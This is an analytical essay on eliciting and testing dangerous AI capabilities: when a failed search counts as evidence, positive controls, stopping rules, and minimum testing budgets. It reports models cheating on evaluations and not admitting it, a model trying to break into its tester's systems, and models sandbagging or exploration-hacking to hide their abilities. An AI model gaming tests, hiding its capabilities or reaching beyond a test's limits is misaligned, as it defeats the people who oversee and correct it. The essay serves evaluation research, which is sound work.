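Once OpenAI had published the weights, it could not withdraw the model, and anyone could keep looking for better methods. The set of methods available to whoever might misuse a model, E in the earlier notation, grows over time, so the highest score achievable with those methods can rise but not fall. A demonstrated capability stays demonstrated, but a null result covers only the methods testers tried, which may soon be out of date.

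After o1-preview's release, people got substantially better coding performance from it with scaffolds such as AIDE. The best method in Kang and colleagues' study also needed no further training, so others could apply it to the same models immediately.

AISI points out that a result can also go out of date because tokens become cheaper. If the price halves, the criminal group in the specimen plan can afford 2 billion tokens instead of 1 billion, and can give each attempt twice as many. If the score rises 5.4 points with each doubling, a model that scored 17.5% at the old allowance would now score about 23%, above the 20% threshold.

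Gringras and Salahshoor measured how outdated the models in academic AI studies already were when they were tested. They identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. Where possible, they compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time, using an index of general capability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

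The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun any tests, so nobody knows how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation.

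Small weaknesses in a test's settings can combine into a large underestimate of a model's capability. In one of their illustrations, nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance, so together they preserve 0.95⁹, or about 63%. This calculation assumes that the settings act independently, but in practice they often don't. In the earlier flaw-finding example, the debugger helped much more when the model also had plenty of tokens.

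Readers often can't tell whether a result is out of date. Only 18% of the full papers gave the date of the tests, and 21% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. Even so, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

Developers usually run dangerous capability tests on their newest models, but null results still become outdated as scaffolds improve and prices fall. If the testers record the date, model version, scaffold and token limit, another team can later rerun the failed tasks on the same version with a better method.

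## When to stop, and what a failed search proves

A flat curve gives testers a reason to stop searching, but a low score could mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the testers looked for it in the wrong way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. Some failed searches are still much better evidence than others, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate the difference.

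### Why one success outweighs many failures

A working attack shows that a model can write one, even if many earlier attempts failed. A failed search is evidence that the model lacks the capability only to the extent that the search would have found the capability if the model had it. The 50 failures caused by the misformatted prompt were therefore no evidence about the model.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises testers who see a 0% pass rate across many trials to suspect a broken task or scoring fault before concluding that the model is incapable. Faults can also hide part of a capability. Kirgis and colleagues report that overly strict limits on numerical answers in CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, led testers to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

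The asymmetry applies to whether a model can do something at all. If the question is how often it does so, a run of failures can be stronger evidence than a success. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at a given rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. The test has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the higher rate is 1%, a test with no harmful answers divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the higher rate is 0.01%, the same result lowers the odds by less than 3%, while a single harmful answer nearly doubles them.

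Cutting the odds in favor of the higher failure rate to a tenth of their starting value takes 458 prompts without a failure when that rate is 1%, but 46,049 when it is 0.01%. A few hundred fixed prompts can therefore provide good evidence about common failures, but very little about rare ones.

### Successes that aren't real

Only a genuine success shows that a model has the capability being tested. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, sorts false successes into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model obtains the answer. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 and one of o3 solving a task with an answer from the internet. In grader gaming, the model exploits a weakness in the scoring. For example, some models crashed a server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

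According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder reports that detected cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the model isn't a reliable check, because models often failed to admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result.

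A false pass can still reveal something dangerous about a model. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. A pass obtained that way would not have shown whether the model could do the intended task, but the attempt is evidence about its hacking ability and its willingness to act outside the test's limits. Testers should record the attempt separately instead of discarding the run.

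The rate of false passes also varies between models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed 3,810 passing runs. On the same 49 tasks from one software benchmark, they confirmed cheating on 24% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed and 73% of those that Claude Fable 5 passed. Many of the agents had found the reference solution in the project's version history. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Test conditions differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by honesty, but they show that a false-pass rate measured on last year's model may be badly wrong for this year's.

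*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. On one science benchmark, two-thirds of the runs contained evidence of shortcuts or of opportunities to take them.

Luck can also produce a false success. A model that guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code is secure will get at least 15 right about 2% of the time. If a team tries 150 set-ups and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 15 is 96%.

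### What counts as replication

The right way to replicate a success depends on what the model produced. If it wrote attack software, testers can run that software on a clean machine without having the model write it again. If it gave an answer it could have guessed or looked up, they need to block access to the answer and run the test again with new questions. Luo and colleagues found that after they blocked the route an agent had used, it could still reach the same information by another route, so they reran the tasks after each repair.

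Testers shouldn't demand that a model succeed every time. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, put 84 recorded passes through four checks. They reran the scoring, traced each answer back to real work, compared the agent's final report with what it had done, and repeated each task five times to see whether the result held. Only 19 (22.6%) survived all four.

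For a dangerous capability, two of those checks are too strict. A model that breaks into a network once in five attempts and then misreports how it did so has still broken in. Between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the model, gave inconsistent results over the five runs, so requiring a pass every time would discard many real capabilities. Even a failed replication can be weak evidence against a capability, because a model that succeeds once in 40 attempts on average will fail 40 further attempts in a row about 36% of the time.

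### The arithmetic of a failed search

Kaur's method needs two numbers. The detection rate, q₁, is the chance that a search reports the capability when the model has it. The false-alarm rate, q₀, is the chance that it reports the capability when the model doesn't. A search therefore fails with probability 1 − q₁ if the capability is present and 1 − q₀ if it is absent. By Bayes' rule, a failed search multiplies the odds of presence by the ratio of these two probabilities. After n independent failed searches,

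odds afterwards = odds before × [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose testers begin with even odds that a model can do something dangerous, and their search has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Each failed search multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.95, or 0.316. Three failures multiply them by 0.0315, which leaves about a 3% chance that the model has the capability. If the detection rate is really 30%, each failure multiplies the odds by only 0.737, and three failures leave about a 29% chance.

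| Detection rate | Chance of presence after one failed search | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 70% | 24% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 42% | 29% | 18% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the search reports the capability equally often whether or not the model has it, so no number of failures is informative. Kaur makes the same point about attack success rates, which evaluators often publish alone. Suppose two procedures both succeed 90% of the time on dangerous models, but the first also succeeds 85% of the time on safe models and the second only 10%. Five failures with the first are weaker evidence that a model is safe than one failure with the second.

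Kaur's rates are illustrations, not measurements of real procedures. If a skilled search has rates of 90% and 10%, one failed search provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in a fixed benchmark where the higher harm rate is 0.1%. This supports leaving prompts open, provided the testers can establish the two rates.

The chance that a model has crossed the threshold despite failed searches also depends on the starting odds. Suppose the previous model came close to the threshold and experts think there is an 80% chance that the new one has crossed it. After three failed searches, each with an independent 70% chance of detecting the capability if it exists, that chance falls to about 10%. If it had started at 50%, it would fall to about 3%.

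Similar arithmetic applies to reported successes. With rates of 70% and 5%, one reported success multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.05, or 14. If two failures follow, the chance that the capability is present is only 58%. That figure is reasonable if nobody has examined the success, since the report might be a false alarm. Once testers have confirmed that the attack software works and that the model wrote it unaided, the false-alarm rate for that success is close to zero, and the two failures no longer matter. Checking one success carefully usually takes less work than running more searches.

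### Why a hundred linked attempts are one trial

In the formula, n is the number of elicitation campaigns, not the number of prompts. A tester who writes a hundred prompts, each in response to the failure of the last, has run one campaign. The prompts share an author, a scaffold and a set of assumptions, so whatever made the first one fail may well make the rest fail too. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting such prompts separately.

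If each prompt has a 5% chance of revealing a capability and the prompts are independent, a hundred prompts will all fail only 0.6% of the time. But when testers run whole campaigns on a model known to have the capability, they may find that 30% of the campaigns miss it. The 30% figure is the one to use, because it includes mistakes that affect an entire campaign.

A campaign counts as a new trial only if it starts from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Even then, independence is a matter of degree. If the 30% miss rate comes entirely from a blind spot that every team shares, such as a tool nobody thinks to provide, the second and third campaigns add no evidence, and the chance that the capability is present stays at 24%.

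The same problem affects fixed prompts, which people often write from a few templates. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction makes the set equivalent to only about 153 independent prompts. Kaur also cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gave harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure doesn't give the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate users would encounter.

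### Deriving the threshold from the costs

How small the remaining chance should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice when the expected harm from release is no greater than the expected cost of delay:

P(present) × L ≤ P(absent) × 1

Dividing both sides by P(absent) × L shows that the odds of presence must be at most 1/L. The odds after testing equal the starting odds, O₀, times the factor by which the failed searches changed them. That factor therefore has to be no greater than

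τ = 1/(L × O₀)

With even odds and a dangerous release 100 times as bad as a delay, τ is 0.01. Three failed campaigns at a 70% detection rate give 0.0315, which is still above τ, but four give just under 0.01. At a 30% detection rate, the testers need 16. At the specimen plan's price of $134,000 per campaign, four cost about $540,000 and 16 cost $2.1 million, so improving the search may be a better use of money than repeating it.

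A developer could make the stopping requirement much easier to meet by choosing a smaller L. If it treated a dangerous release as only ten times as bad as a delay, two campaigns would be enough at the higher detection rate. Nobody can measure L for a catastrophe, but writing it into the plan lets outsiders see how the developer has weighed their safety against its schedule.

### Everything rests on the positive control

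The only direct way to measure the detection rate is to run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures find the capability in them. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the 3% case or the 29% case applies.

Measuring the detection rate well takes many campaigns. If a procedure finds the capability in seven of ten control campaigns, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. If the true rate is at the lower end, three failures on the new model would still leave a 24% chance that it has the capability. Three successes out of three rule out only detection rates below 37% at the 5% level, and one success out of one rules out only rates below 5%. Ten control campaigns at the specimen plan's scale would cost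 $1.3 million and take 1,600 person-hours. Automated search makes repetition more practical because it needs far fewer hours of human work.

When the detection rate is uncertain, a failed search is weaker evidence of absence than the average rate suggests. If the rate is equally likely to be 70% or 30%, three failures leave an 18% chance that the capability is present. Using the average of 50% in the formula would give 13%.

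The control also has to be about as hard to elicit as the new model. If the control passes 90% of the tasks, even a five-task test will almost always detect its ability, but a new model that could pass 20% of such tasks would fail all five about 33% of the time. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) reports the same problem in a study of emotion and audio. The controls passed and the analysis found no effect in individual people, but a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper recommends reporting such a calculation alongside the controls.

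The people searching shouldn't know which model is the control. If they know a capability is there, they will probably search for longer than they otherwise would, and the measured detection rate will be too high.

Testers can estimate the false-alarm rate with a negative control, a model they are confident lacks the capability. Kaur expects this rate to be harder to establish and recommends using an upper limit when there is no good estimate. Using an upper limit makes a failed search weaker evidence that the capability is absent, which is the safer error. The exact rate matters little for a null result. In the earlier example, lowering the rate from 5% to zero reduces the remaining chance only from 3.1% to 2.6%.

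### Tests on models with hidden abilities

Password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, are difficult controls for elicitation methods. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

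In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) found that the type of task also affects which methods work. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs) did not. Fine-tuning's clear advantage on circuit-broken models came from a programming task. Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

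A later retest complicates that advice. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried six methods on four models, a base version and an instruct version (trained to follow instructions) of each of these two kinds. The table gives the accuracy each method reached.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
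|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

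The last method, the researchers' own, changes a few of the components that the model uses to combine information from different words. The researchers chose components whose connections weaken when the model underperforms. The method did well on all four models, but a simple prompt beat it on two of them.

If 40% accuracy counted as finding the ability, writing the start of the answer would have found it in three of the four models, and ordinary fine-tuning in only one. No method would have found it in the fourth model. Four related models are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that the rate depends on both the method and the model. Fine-tuning results also varied between runs, with a spread of ±17 points over five runs of the full version on the first model. A team that ran it only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

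The same study tested ordinary models instructed to underperform. Five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on a general knowledge test from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%, so a detection rate measured on one model would not have applied to the other.

### A search by people who didn't know the answer

Most of these studies measure methods in isolation, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested a whole team. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, or deliberately score below their ability. A blue team then tried to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made any of the five.

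The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it considered fit to deploy was Cedar, a sandbagger that the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model. Prompts that raised Cedar's score raised some harmless models' scores by more.

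The team then had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on one correct solution to a task from the test restored its full performance. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time before it could train on those. Afterwards, the researchers found that training on one solved exercise would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Training on other kinds of task worked poorly against a model that sandbagged so narrowly. Training against refusals did not raise either sandbagger's performance.

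The specimen plan for the hacking test requires 160 person-hours, the same as the blue team's first phase, and the only fine-tuning it requires is to reduce refusals. A model like Oak could defeat this plan. The plan should also require training on a few correct solutions from the tuning tasks, in several separate runs.

A single demonstration also raised some harmless models' scores. These were false alarms for the blue team, which was looking for deceit, but not for a team that only wants to know what a model can do, provided the higher score reflects real ability. In noughts and crosses, however, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one game, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Those scores would mislead both teams, and using different tasks in the final test would expose the problem.

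### When a model underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging lowers the detection rate on the new model but not on the control, so the rate measured on the control is too high for the new model and a failed search looks like stronger evidence of absence than it is. Suppose campaigns detect the capability 70% of the time in a cooperative model but only 10% of the time in one that hides it. If there is a 20% chance that the new model would hide the capability if it had it, then after three failures there is still a 16% chance that the capability is present, compared with 3% if hiding were impossible. After ten failures the chance is still about 10%.

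Further campaigns of the same kind add little because the model behaves the same way in each one. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one policy whenever it recognises a test, that policy limits how much evidence all the tests together can provide. Testers then need a method that works on models that hide their ability, such as fine-tuning on correct solutions, and a control model that also hides its ability.

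Recent experiments suggest that models will underperform if they have a reason to. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave a model ordinary data-analysis questions with a note saying that high scores would count as a sign of dangerous capability. The model underperformed on 43% of them. After it was trained on documents saying that developers penalise high scores, the figure rose to 96%. The training made the incentive unusually explicit, but the 43% rate before it suggests that testers shouldn't tell a model in the prompt that it is taking a dangerous capability test.

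Fine-tuning isn't a complete answer, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) shows that researchers can train a model to avoid the successful behaviour during such training, which leaves nothing to reward. In the study's tests of leading models, this avoidance was rare with minimal scaffolding, but some models began to do it as the scaffolding increased. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for its own reasons. Detection rates from password-locked controls are therefore best treated as upper limits.

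### When to stop repeating one set-up

AISI has published optstop, a tool for deciding when a test has been repeated often enough. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains that evaluators usually run every task a fixed number of times, even after the result is clear. As results arrive, optstop updates its estimate of the success rate and a 97% credible interval, the range that should contain the true rate with 97% probability. By default, it stops the test when that interval is less than five percentage points wide, but it can stop earlier if the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

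Low success rates need more care because a few more attempts might reveal a rare success. When the estimate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so the actual interval has to be narrower than one percentage point. In a simplified calculation with no prior information, narrowing the interval to five points takes about 70 straight failures, and narrowing it to one point takes about 350. Optstop uses a more elaborate statistical model, so its numbers will differ.

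Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and its scores differed from the full runs' scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The lowest success rate in these settings was about 5%, so the extra caution was never triggered. Pilditch examined it in a separate analysis.

The 1% limit may be too low for dangerous capabilities. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts gets no extra caution, yet an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with it has an 87% chance of at least one success. Optstop can also stop before every task has been tried. In the three settings with continuous scores, it would have stopped after 54 to 142 attempts, leaving at least 58 of the 200 tasks untried. That does little harm to an estimate of the average score, but one of the untried tasks might be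 the only one that reveals a dangerous skill. A capability test should require at least one attempt at every task before stopping.

Optstop also assumes that results within a group are interchangeable, so their order carries no information. Like a drug trial's futility rule, it therefore works for repeated runs of one set-up but not for a search in which each attempt should improve on the last. Testers can use it for the final measurement and for comparing shortlisted set-ups, and use any computation it saves for more searching.

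### Comparing reasons to stop

A plan can name several reasons for ending a test, and each supports a different report.

| Reason to stop | What the testers can report | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed success | The model has the capability | The testers missed a leaked answer or scoring fault |
| The floor is spent | This amount of effort did not find the capability | The team may have spent the effort badly |
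| The curve is flat | More effort of the same kind adds little | Another method might raise the score |
| The positive control failed | The test was inconclusive | The control may be harder to elicit than the new model |

Only a confirmed success is enough by itself to justify ending the search. In the specimen plan, the team can stop at the eighth genuine pass unless it also needs to know how far the model exceeds the threshold.

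A null result requires that the team has put in the planned minimum effort and that the score has stopped rising. Neither is enough alone, because a team can use up its hours on poor prompts while the score is still climbing, or reach a plateau on the first afternoon with a method that was never going to work. If the score levels off before the team has reached the minimum, the team should use the remaining effort to try a different method.

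The team should run the control first. If the procedure can't find a capability known to be there, further work on the new model is wasted until the team repairs the procedure. A capability already found in the new model still counts after a failed control, since a search that misses most capabilities may still find one. After a repair, the team has to repeat the control campaigns because the old detection rate no longer applies.

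A null result that met all these conditions might read: "Three separate teams failed to find the capability. The same procedure found it in seven of ten campaigns on a control model trained to hide it." Readers could put those numbers into the formula with their own starting odds. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave even the exact numbers of harmful outputs and trials.

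## Whether a fixed budget curbs or licenses weak testing

A developer can meet a planned minimum of effort and still search badly for dangerous capabilities. Supporters of a minimum think publishing it would stop companies from giving up early. Critics think companies would do just enough to meet it and then treat the question as settled. Both could be right, since a minimum might lead careless companies to do more and careful ones to do less.

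### The case for a published floor

A company that promises to search thoroughly and then stops after three days hasn't clearly broken its promise. If it promised 160 person-hours and logged 24, anyone can see the shortfall. A fixed budget also helps testers inside the company, who can point to it when a manager wants to cut their time before a launch.

A floor on testing time also limits when a team can stop. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each day of work has a 5% chance of exposing it. A team would miss it 77% of the time if it stopped after five days and 36% of the time if it worked for 20. The 36% figure is too low, because the same people tend to repeat the same mistakes. But with a 20-day floor, a team hoping for a null result could not stop on the fifth day just because it had found nothing.

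Stated budgets also make null results easier to compare. Two companies may both report that their models can't help a novice build a biological weapon, even though one searched for two days and the other for two months. Without the figures, a regulator would have to give the two reports equal weight.

Medicine offers some evidence that public commitments change what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, after researchers had begun registering their main outcome in advance, two did. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Registration in these trials curbed a bias towards finding benefits, whereas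 an AI developer may be biased towards finding no dangerous capabilities.

### The case against

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people from liability if they meet its conditions. A minimum testing budget could come to work the same way. A tester who wanted another month before release would have to explain why the official minimum wasn't enough, and after a disaster the company could show that it had done everything the plan required.

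Suppose five developers now spend 80, 120, 160, 300 and 600 person-hours on a test, an average of 252. If a regulator sets a minimum of 160 and all five then spend exactly that, the smallest effort doubles, but the average falls by more than a third. If the developer that used to spend 600 hours has the most capable model, the public may be less safe than before.

Anthropic's first safety policy required comprehensive assessments every three months. According to the changelog in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this schedule forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods, so the company lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic had an interest in a lighter schedule, but its account is plausible, and a minimum number of testing hours could cause a similar problem.

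A company can also choose to measure its testing budget in whichever unit is easiest for it to supply. A developer owns or rents large numbers of computers, so it can use billions of tokens overnight on prompts that hardly differ. Experienced security testers are scarcer. A minimum budget stated only in tokens would let the developer meet it with plenty of computing and little of the testers' time.

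The most serious objection is that a developer who writes its own plan can choose a budget that keeps its model below the threshold. Suppose the developer has privately measured how the model's score changes with the number of tokens per attempt, and knows the score will cross the threshold at about 14 million. It could register a budget of 10 million, follow the plan exactly, and report that the model was below the threshold.

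Supporters can correctly reply that the same developer could have tested with 10 million tokens and no plan. A badly set floor therefore does harm mainly when readers wrongly assume that a search that met it would probably have found the capability. They become more confident, but the model is no safer. Publishing the detection rate on a positive control beside the hours would remove most of that false confidence.

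### Evidence from researchers who wanted a null result

In *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, Chuard and colleagues (2019) studied bias in people who hope to find no effect, whereas most research on bias concerns people who hope to find one. In many animal experiments, researchers assign subjects at random to a treatment or control group, then check that the groups don't already differ in, say, body size. They hope for no difference, because a difference would cast doubt on the main result. Chance alone should produce a statistically significant difference in 5% of these checks.

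In 250 studies from behavioural ecology, significant differences were rarer than expected by chance (p = .005). Some researchers may have adjusted the analysis until the difference went away, which Chuard and colleagues call reverse p-hacking. Others may have left out of their papers the checks that found a difference. The data don't show which happened, but either would be a problem in a capability test. The researchers in these studies had much less at stake than a company with a product to release.

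Drug companies have stakes closer to an AI developer's. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed comparisons of industry-funded and other medical studies. The industry-funded studies reported favourable results for the sponsor's product about 27% more often. Yet they did no worse on the usual measures of quality, such as proper randomisation, and did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was receiving which treatment.

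A procedural minimum is not enough to prevent bias, because a sponsor can follow good procedure in a trial designed to favour its drug. Heres and colleagues (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and summarised the pattern in their title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. In nine out of ten company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Three drugs can't each be better than the next in a circle, so the quality of the drugs can't explain all of these results. The likely sources of bias they identified included the doses and the choice of patients. A rival drug works less well if its dose is too low and causes more side effects if its dose is too high.

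The pattern is even stronger in non-inferiority trials, where careless work helps the sponsor. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored and almost always favor the industry sponsor* (Flacco et al., 2015) examined drug comparisons published in 2011. In 55 of the 57 industry-funded non-inferiority or equivalence trials, the sponsor got the result it wanted. This doesn't show that the 55 results were wrong, because companies may run such trials only when they expect to succeed.

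AI developers do sometimes report findings that go against their own interests. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming Astra model, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. It kept testing and, according to its *Path to Astra*, concluded on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computation.

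So a developer won't always choose the convenient answer, at least when the capability is strong enough to show up within days. A weaker or better-hidden capability would test the developer's motives more, because the developer would have to keep funding a search that had so far found nothing.

On this evidence, a minimum budget should help prevent testers from rushing or stopping early. It offers little protection when the tasks, tools or token limits already favour a null result, and in drug research sponsors seem to exert much of their influence on results through similar design choices.

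### What current rules ask for

The most detailed official rules on elicitation are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and are at least state of the art. Developers must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk. The appendix lists scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as methods, but doesn't specify a number of tokens, attempts or hours.

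Appendix 3.4 comes closest to setting an amount. It requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods. But a team could spend 15 of those days building its tests and only five on elicitation, and still match the example. The budget for computation need only be "adequate".

The code does give regulators material for judging a search. Before releasing a model, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains how it elicited the model and what access and resources the testers had. The developer must also allow for possible under-elicitation when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would probably expose a fault that spoiled half the runs, with only a 3% chance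 of missing it, but they would have a 59% chance of missing a fault that affected one run in ten. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

Matching a misuse actor is the right aim, but the developer still decides who that actor is and how much the actor could spend. A developer could lower the specimen plan's floor by changing one guess about what a tester's hour is worth, and still sincerely claim to have matched the criminal group.

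OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI sets some scores in advance that may indicate a dangerous capability, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Under this default, an unfinished search is a disadvantage for the company. However, the sections on assessing and accepting risk set no minimum effort, and the final decision rests on "a holistic judgment", so the company can decide that a short search has ruled the capability out.

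OpenAI lists the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, among the documents that inform its approach. The framework is voluntary advice on managing AI risks of every kind, and it sets no minimum for elicitation.

Anthropic's changelog records that in October 2024 the company replaced some specific rules, including one about "using 1% of compute for elicitation", with a general duty to match the efforts it expects from adversaries, because new research can make specific methods out of date. In the current text, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk but sets no budget. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current in December.

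Anthropic's reason for dropping the 1% is sound for a rule that specifies a technique, but weaker for one that specifies a share of computation, because the amount required grows with the model. The company could have kept the 1% as a minimum and added the duty to match adversaries. Without the number, outsiders can no longer check whether its effort has fallen.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also ties its protocols to specified capability levels. Google's October report on a new model, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has about a page on elicitation, followed by a section on independent outside testing.

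American law may discourage companies from committing to specific numbers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The state would have a simpler case against a company that promised 160 hours and delivered 150 than against one that promised "significant effort". A legal minimum for every developer would remove this advantage of vagueness, but it is also the kind of rule most likely to become a safe harbour.

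### What companies promise and disclose

The same December 2025 ratings scored 12 companies' frameworks on whether they justified their elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI received 90% for describing several strategies with expertise. Anthropic and Microsoft received 75% because they acknowledged the need to match attackers and listed methods, but "without quantitative specifics". Five companies received zero. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score may no longer apply.

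These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its framework suggests. The scores also depend on who reads the frameworks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's other main safety document "does not discuss details of the capability evals".

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what eight of them disclosed in 2025 about elicitation for one model each.

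| Developer and model | Attempts or running time | Other methods disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts at long virology questions; flexible token limits in hacking tests | Prompts revised after reading failures; tools; a version that seldom refuses |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts at hacking tasks | Tools in hacking tests; special training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant" |
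| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10–50 attempts in hacking tests; 50 in tests for deception; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 of two hours in AI research | Scaffolds; tools; open-ended conversations |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned |

OpenAI did not specify which of its special methods it used in each test, so a reader couldn't tell whether the biological tests involved any extra training. None of the entries lists person-hours or the number of set-ups the testers tried.

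Google DeepMind's figures for AI research show why setting a minimum total running time isn't enough. Two arrangements each come to about 32 hours, but one gives the model many short attempts and the other gives it fewer long ones. A model that needs more than 45 minutes for a task would fail under the first and might pass under the second, so a 32-hour minimum would leave open the important choice of how long each attempt can run.

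### A floor without a cap

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum budget but no maximum, so that a team can't claim to have exhausted its official budget while the score is still rising. METR's token limit rose 16-fold during 2025, which supports having no maximum.

Removing the cap changes little by itself, though, because a team that wants a null result will stop at the floor even if it is allowed to continue. A cap is dangerous if the plan lets the team reach it and declare the model safe, but it does little harm if a score still rising at the cap makes the result inconclusive, as in the specimen plan.

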